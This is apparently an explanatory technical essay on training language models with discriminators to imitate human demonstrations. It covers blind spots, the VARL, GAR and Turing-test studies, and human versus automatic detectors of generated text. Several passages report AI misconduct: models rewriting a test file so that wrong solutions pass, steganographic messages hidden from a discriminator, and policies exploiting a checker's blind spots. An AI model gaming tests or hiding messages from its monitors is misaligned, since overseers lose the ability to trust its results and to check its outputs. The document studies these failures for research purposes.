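Something like this may have happened in the successful run. Its AUC stayed close to chance, moving from 0.52 to 0.54. But the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a more general measure of the distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations, rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. By this measure, the policy moved away from GPT-5.1 even while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated its responses more highly. Wiliński and colleagues therefore warn that an AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that the policy matches the demonstrations.

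PARED's discriminator can't detect differences outside its eight features. If a draft promises a refund the customer isn't entitled to, the promise can affect the discriminator's output only by changing the draft's length, topics or scores. Refitting adjusts the coefficients but can't add a feature for whether the promise is correct.

*TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) used a discriminator with a similar blind spot. It trained a robot arm to put objects on a plate, with a stronger trained policy as the demonstrator. The discriminator received eight joint positions but nothing about the object, so an arm that made the right movements just beside the object could earn the same reward as one that picked it up. Training still raised the share of attempts in which the object reached the plate from 26.2% to 76.6%, which suggests that a partial view of the task can be enough when the movements and the result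 usually go together. The object was still on the plate at the end in only 58.6% of attempts, but the blind spot may not be the cause, because the demonstrator's rate also fell, from 93.8% for reaching the plate to 77.3% for staying there.

Giving the discriminator more information does not guarantee a better reward. In an early version, Zhu and Wang also gave it the arm's actions. It soon distinguished the two policies with nearly 99.8% accuracy, but the arm's success rate stayed at about 25%. The versions also differed in other settings, including how fast the policy learned, so the extra inputs may not be the cause of the low success rate.

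Rare behaviour is a problem even for a discriminator that could detect it in principle. Suppose a policy gives dangerous advice in reply to one kind of letter, which makes up one in 100,000 prompts. A pass over 200,000 prompts would include about two such letters, which is hardly enough to learn from. If the training prompts include no such letters, the discriminator gets no examples, however often the program refits it. Each correction also comes after a delay, which can lead to the cycling described earlier.

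### A policy more capable than its discriminator

A decade ago, AI safety researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a more general version of this concern. Taylor and colleagues asked how to train a system that reliably answers questions as a particular person would. They considered using a GAN, but warned that this could fail if the discriminator isn't capable enough. If it can detect errors in grammar but not in content, the policy will learn only to write grammatical answers.

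GAD's poor results in mathematics look like a mild case, since its discriminator probably couldn't tell whether a solution was right.

Making the discriminator more capable doesn't always help. In a section on human oversight, Taylor and colleagues point out that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. A system that writes novels could copy an obscure book and reword it. A reader with both books could spot this at once, but a more intelligent reader who has never read the original might not.

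The clearest example is steganography, the hiding of messages. Suppose a policy generates pictures of cats. The lowest-order bits of each pixel have almost no visible effect, and in a picture with no hidden message they would be random. The policy could replace them with a message encrypted for a third party. Without the private key, the encrypted bits also look random, so no practical discriminator could do better than guessing. The reward gives the policy no reason to hide messages, but it would not stop a policy that did so for some other reason.

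Alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more optimistic analysis in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a post on the website Arbital. In his scheme, a human and an AI system both perform a task, and an evaluator tries to tell which produced each result. The AI tries to pass for the human, while the human always completes the task but otherwise tries to pass for the AI, for instance by avoiding methods the AI can't copy.

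Christiano's scheme addresses the case where the policy is too weak to imitate its demonstrator. Suppose a model is trained to imitate clerks' letters, but the clerks often phone the warehouse before they reply and the model can't. The discriminator could recognise a clerk's letter by the information from the warehouse, and the model would get little reward even for good letters. Under the scheme, the clerks would look for good replies that don't need a phone call. If no such replies exist, training fails. Christiano compares this to a person who can only walk and a machine that can only crawl, which have no way of moving in common.

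Christiano also gives two reasons to expect such a system to be safe. First, training rewards the system only for passing as human, not for achieving anything in the world. Second, people very rarely do anything catastrophic, so an evaluator that can recognise a catastrophic action would treat it as evidence that the AI system produced it, and the system would lose reward.

Both arguments depend on the evaluator's abilities. Christiano assumes it can learn to tell success at the task from failure, and the argument about catastrophes applies only to those it can recognise. A discriminator lacks these abilities in its blind spots. The scheme therefore deals better with a policy that is too weak than with one that is too strong.

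In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter defend imitation more broadly, rejecting six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. They mainly argue that more powerful optimisation brings such a system closer to being indistinguishable from humans, which they consider a safe target.

However, their argument concerns supervised learning, as in SFT, where there is no discriminator to fool. An adversarially trained policy is trained to produce outputs that one particular discriminator can't distinguish from human ones. More powerful optimisation makes those outputs more human only where that discriminator can distinguish the two. Elsewhere, it may just make the policy better at finding the discriminator's blind spots.

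One possible remedy is to make the policy's outputs easier to check. Taylor and colleagues discuss Christiano's suggestion that a system produce a report along with each output. A novel might come with a list of the books it draws on, and training would reward informative reports, even those that reveal plagiarism. They doubt that anyone yet knows what such a report should contain in general, since it would also have to reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought of.

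A more capable discriminator may be harder to exploit, but it can make training less stable. GAD's students did worse with larger discriminators, and Christiano likewise notes that GANs need the generator and discriminator to be roughly equal in capability. RARO's critic reasons before giving its verdict, which may improve a discriminator without making it larger.

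## What resemblance to humans does and does not secure

Suppose the office trains its policy until the discriminator can no longer tell the drafts from the clerks' letters. The drafts have the clerks' tone, length and habits, but may still promise the wrong refund. Programming tasks are a good test of how much correctness comes with resemblance, because a program can check the answers.

Damani and colleagues ran this test as part of their work on VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), the method that combines a discriminator with a verifier. The reward described earlier can be written as

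$$R = V \times D$$

where $V$ is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. The policy's average reward is therefore its pass rate times the average $D$ of its passing outputs. A policy that passes 60% of the time with an average $D$ of 0.5 earns 0.30. It can earn more by passing more often or by making its passing outputs more like the demonstrations.

The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the verifier, since a failed output gets no reward whatever its $D$. Otherwise it could separate human from generated outputs mostly by detecting broken programs, which the verifier already does. To keep training steady, the discriminator starts training 20 steps early and skips updates while its accuracy on the latest batch is above 80%. Half of its generated examples are recent, and the other half are a random sample of all outputs that have passed since training began.

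### Repairing programs

The first task was to repair faulty Python programs from programming contests, with human programmers' repairs as the demonstrations. The dataset had 22,000 training examples and 500 test examples. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, reasoned before writing each repair, but the discriminator received only the problem, the faulty program and the repaired one. Damani and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of tokens each repair inserted or deleted, which is usually small for human repairs.

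VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. Training on the verifier alone reached a similar accuracy, but the policy learned to rewrite programs from scratch, against the prompt's instructions. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy. SFT also gave small edits and low accuracy.

In one published example, a program contains two mistakes. It stores nothing where it should store a sorted list, and it uses the wrong symbol for powers. The SFT model corrected only the symbol. The model trained on the verifier alone replaced the whole program with another incorrect one. VARL corrected both mistakes and left the rest unchanged.

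The size of an edit is visible in the text, but whether the repair works depends on what the program does when it runs. A repair with one wrong symbol looks much like a correct one, so a discriminator that scores it without working through the program is unlikely to detect the error. The policy learned the programmers' style of editing from the reward for resemblance and learned to fix bugs from the verifier.

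### Writing stories

No program can verify a story, so for their second task Damani and colleagues replaced the verifier with a language-model judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared each generated story with a human one for the same prompt, and $V$ was 1 if it chose the generated story. The demonstrations were 25,000 highly rated stories by Reddit users, and the policy was Llama-3.1-8B after SFT. A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the final results, so that the policy would get less credit for merely matching Gemini's preferences.

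VARL raised the share of wins against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's verdict alone did slightly better but made the stories much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, a fault that was rare with every other method. GPT-5.5 also sorted 200 stories from each method by 15 features, such as genre, pacing and type of ending. VARL's stories were more varied than those produced by training on the verdict alone, and their mix of features was closer to the human one. When a KL penalty towards the SFT model was used instead, even the strongest one tested left the stories further from the human mix than VARL did, and it limited the win rate.

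GPT-5.5 still preferred the human story in almost four out of five comparisons. A policy can evidently come close to the human mix of genres, tones and endings while writing noticeably worse stories.

### Choosing what the discriminator receives

The discriminator in this experiment received Gemini's descriptions of the stories. Each description covered plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, with at most three sentences on each. When the discriminator received whole stories instead, it relied on their length, and the policy won fewer of Gemini's comparisons during training.

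A classifier can quickly learn to use a story's length as a cue, whereas judging its plot is much harder. Descriptions of at most 15 sentences are about the same length for short and long stories, so they remove most of this cue. Deleting length from PARED's list of features had a similar effect, but with descriptions the designer only has to write a prompt saying what to describe.

If $\phi(y)$ is the description of story $y$, the reward pushes the policy to match the distribution of $\phi(y)$. By design, it does not depend on anything $\phi$ leaves out. For example, if every story contained the same odd turn of phrase, the descriptions might never mention it.

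The descriptions also contain opinions, since the prompt asks Gemini to assess each story's coherence and originality. The discriminator can therefore learn that human stories get better assessments, which would make the reward closer to a quality score than to a measure of imitation. The descriptions also cover some of GPT-5.5's 15 features, including tone and originality, so VARL's closeness to the human mix is less surprising for those features than it would be for ones the descriptions omit.

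### A verifier that the policy can cheat

The third task, a puzzle from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026), used a verifier with a deliberate flaw. The model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It receives a solution file to fill in and a test file that it should not change, and returns both. The verifier runs the returned test file, so a model can pass by rewriting the test to accept anything.

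Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on this task. The demonstrations came from another model, o4-mini, and 10% of them involved cheating. To measure true accuracy, the researchers ran each solution against the original test.

VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly matching training on the original test, and the resulting model cheated 1% of the time. Training the same SFT model on the flawed verifier alone led it to cheat more than 96% of the time, with or without a KL penalty.

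The KL penalty was weak compared with the reward gained by cheating. If the SFT model cheats 10% of the time, as its demonstrations did, a policy that always cheats in the same way as the SFT model has a KL divergence of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ from it. At the largest weight tested, 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, while raising the pass rate from 20% to 100% adds 0.8 to the reward. The weight would have to be about 35 times larger to cancel that gain, which would probably also hold back honest learning.

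VARL's policy began to cheat around step 30 but soon stopped. The formula for a perfect discriminator explains why it stopped. If half of the policy's passing outputs cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations, a cheating output gets a $D$ of $0.1/(0.1+0.5)\approx 0.17$ and an honest one gets 0.64.

The same formula doesn't explain why cheating stayed at 1%. At that rate, cheats are rarer in the policy's outputs than in the demonstrations, so a perfect discriminator would give them a $D$ of 0.91 and honest solutions only 0.48. The reward should have pushed cheating back up. One likely reason it didn't is that the discriminator also trained on a random sample of older outputs, which included cheats from step 30. A policy that almost never cheats also gives GRPO few cheats to reinforce. So the low rate may be due as much to the details of training as to the demonstrations, and Damani and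 colleagues warn that VARL won't always prevent cheating.

### Multiplying and adding

Damani and colleagues also tried adding $D$ to the verifier's result instead of multiplying the two. The table compares the two rewards on three outputs, using made-up values of $D$ for a discriminator that has learned to recognise cheating.

| Output | V | D | V × D | V + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
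| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cheats | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Early in training, an honest attempt succeeds perhaps 20% of the time. With addition, the average reward is 0.70 for an honest attempt and 1.05 for cheating, so cheating is rewarded more until honest attempts succeed more than 55% of the time. With multiplication, the averages are 0.10 and 0.05, so honesty is already rewarded more. In the experiments, addition did much worse than multiplication on the puzzle with the flawed verifier. The choice made little difference in program repair, where there was no comparable way to cheat. A larger weight on $D$ might have made addition work better, but someone would have to find the right weight, which isn't necessary with multiplication.

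With multiplication, if all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, they all receive zero reward, and the policy learns nothing from them, even if some were much better than others.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) add rewards together for this reason in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*. Their policy, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solves mathematical problems. A program divides the reasoning into pieces of up to about 320 tokens, and a smaller model, the discriminator, labels each piece as sound or unsound. The reward is the share of pieces labeled sound, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. A wrong answer with every piece labeled sound therefore earns the same reward as a correct answer with none labeled sound.

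Liu and colleagues first train the discriminator on o4-mini's judgements of whether pieces of reasoning are sound, so that its approval indicates more than resemblance. During the main training, the discriminator earns reward for telling the policy's reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's and for giving verdicts that agree with whether the final answer was correct. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, averaged over 30 runs.

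| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% |
| Plus a frozen discriminator | 58.6% |
| Plus a discriminator that learns to agree with the final answers | 59.4% |
| Plus a discriminator that learns to recognise DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 60.2% |
| Plus a discriminator that learns both | 61.3% |

Training the discriminator to recognise DeepSeek-R1's reasoning added less than two points, or about half a problem. Much of the improvement came from judging whether each step was sound, which a frozen discriminator could already do.

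The discriminator's judgements can be useful even without a final answer. In another test, Liu and colleagues stopped the policy after three pieces of reasoning and used only these judgements as the reward. Accuracy reached 57.7% after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours of rewarding correct answers.

They also used the method purely for imitation, by training the discriminator to recognise Gemini's style of reasoning. Human experts could at first tell the policy's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time, but afterwards only 55.9%. The resemblance increased greatly, but this comparison doesn't measure whether the reasoning improved.

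### Human-like answers can be wrong

The program repairs show that a policy can acquire a human style without becoming more accurate. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found a similar split in social media replies. They had nine language models write 20 candidate replies to each message, then selected the one a classifier rated most likely to be human-written and, separately, the one closest in meaning to the real person's reply.

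The two methods chose the same reply only 5% to 10% of the time, when chance would give 5%. On Bluesky, the replies that best fooled the classifier had a median similarity in meaning of 0.32 to the real ones, compared with 0.51 for the other method and 0.36 for replies from a simpler prompt without any selection. The 0.51 is inflated because that method used the real reply to make its choice. The Turing-RL paper also points out that a person could have replied in many other ways, so a different meaning isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, choosing for human style did not bring the content closer to what people said.

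Imitation can reward correctness when human demonstrations are correct more often than the model's drafts. If clerks nearly always get refunds right and the model often gets them wrong, a discriminator that can check refunds will penalise the errors. RARO's critic works this way in mathematics. The approach requires a discriminator that can check correctness, though, and where a verifier exists, using it is safer.

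### Demonstrators' faults

If the clerks misquote a refund rule in a tenth of their letters, a model that imitates them perfectly will misquote it in a tenth of its drafts. A small share of bad examples can have a large effect when further training rewards the fault. Khalifa and colleagues found that a model can learn to cheat from SFT data in which only 1% of the examples contain cheating, and that later reinforcement learning amplifies the cheating and spreads it to other kinds of task.

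A reward for resemblance can even favor human faults that a model doesn't have. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with a person and a model at the same time and decide which was human. Some of the most accurate decisions were based on one partner not knowing something that any AI system would know. A model trained to pass this test would have to pretend not to know such things, which few people want from an assistant.

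Selecting the demonstrations can exclude some faults. Damani and colleagues, for example, kept only highly rated stories. A verifier also helps by removing the reward for faults it can detect. Neither method removes faults that the people choosing the examples overlook and the verifier doesn't test for.

### Doing better than the demonstrators

Suppose the policy produces a kind of letter that customers like better than anything the clerks write. The clerks never write such letters, so $\rho$ is zero and a perfect discriminator gives them a $D$ of zero, the same score it gives nonsense. A pure imitation reward therefore discourages improvements on the clerks' letters.

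VARL relaxes this limit without removing it. The policy can earn a high reward for repairing a program that most programmers could not fix, provided the repair looks like something a programmer would write. An ingenious repair that doesn't look like a programmer's work still earns close to zero. VARL therefore allows the policy to succeed more often than the demonstrators, but not by using unfamiliar methods.

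Another reply is that a model can surpass other experts by imitating excellent demonstrators. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of leading creative-writing programmes and several AI models to write short passages in the style of famous authors. Other trained writers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and examples, these readers strongly preferred the human passages. After ChatGPT was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, they preferred its passages in about 74% of comparisons for style and 58% for quality.

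This was supervised fine-tuning without a discriminator, but the point about demonstrators still applies. The models beat trained writers who were also imitating the famous authors. The comparison did not include the famous authors themselves, so it doesn't show that a model can surpass the people it learned from.

### Human judges and classifiers

Whether anyone can tell a policy's outputs from human ones also depends on the judge. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) generated passages with GPT-2 using three sampling methods and trained a separate classifier for each method. They compared the classifiers with university students who had practised on ten examples. The table shows accuracy on passages of 192 tokens, where guessing would give 50%.

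| How the model chose each token | Classifier | People |
|---|---|---|
| From the 40 most likely tokens | 88% | 64% |
| From the most likely tokens, up to 96% of the probability | 81% | 77% |
| From all tokens | 79% | 71% |

Restricting GPT-2 to the 40 most likely tokens at each step prevented the strange word choices and contradictions that people notice. It also made the model overuse common words, which people miss but a classifier easily detects. A policy trained to please human judges may therefore become easier for a classifier to detect.

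Recent Turing tests show the same gap. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its prompt told it to act like a shy young person who uses slang. As with Turing-RL's chat messages, they found the imitation more convincing than real human writing. Without the persona, the figure was 36%. The prompt changed the model's manner but not its abilities, so the test mostly measured manner.

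Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 pairs of these conversations to automatic judges. The human judges had been right about 55% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns, was right 89% of the time. The conversations therefore contained detectable differences that most people had missed.

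The automatic judges each had a different weakness. The persona lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy from 96% to 59% but hardly affected GPTZero. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot whose text doesn't resemble a modern model's, while Opus 4.6 recognised ELIZA every time.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separate two reasons why a judge may fail to tell human from generated outputs. Either the outputs match, or they differ and the judge doesn't use the difference. A simple classifier using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could tell GPT-5's short answers to questions about story characters from human ones 92.5% of the time. When asked to pick the human answer, people scored 0.27 and GPT-5 scored 2.01 on a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing. People failed here because they missed differences that were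 present in the answers.

More time or experience can make people much better judges. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), people who rarely used language models did little better than chance at recognising generated articles. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one of 300 articles. They noticed overused words, formulaic structure and a lack of originality. Paraphrasing the articles or rewriting them to seem more human did not remove all of these signs. Of the automatic detectors tested, only Pangram did about as well.

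Pangram, however, is a frozen classifier, and a change in how a model writes can defeat it. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, it detected 97% of passages from models that had only received instructions, but 3% of those from models fine-tuned on an author's works. Ippolito and colleagues found a similar drop when only the sampling method changed. A classifier trained on text sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step correctly classified only 44% of text sampled from all tokens, which is worse than guessing. Fooling a frozen detector is therefore weak evidence of resemblance. A better test is to train a new classifier on the policy's latest outputs and have experienced readers check for errors of meaning that it may miss.
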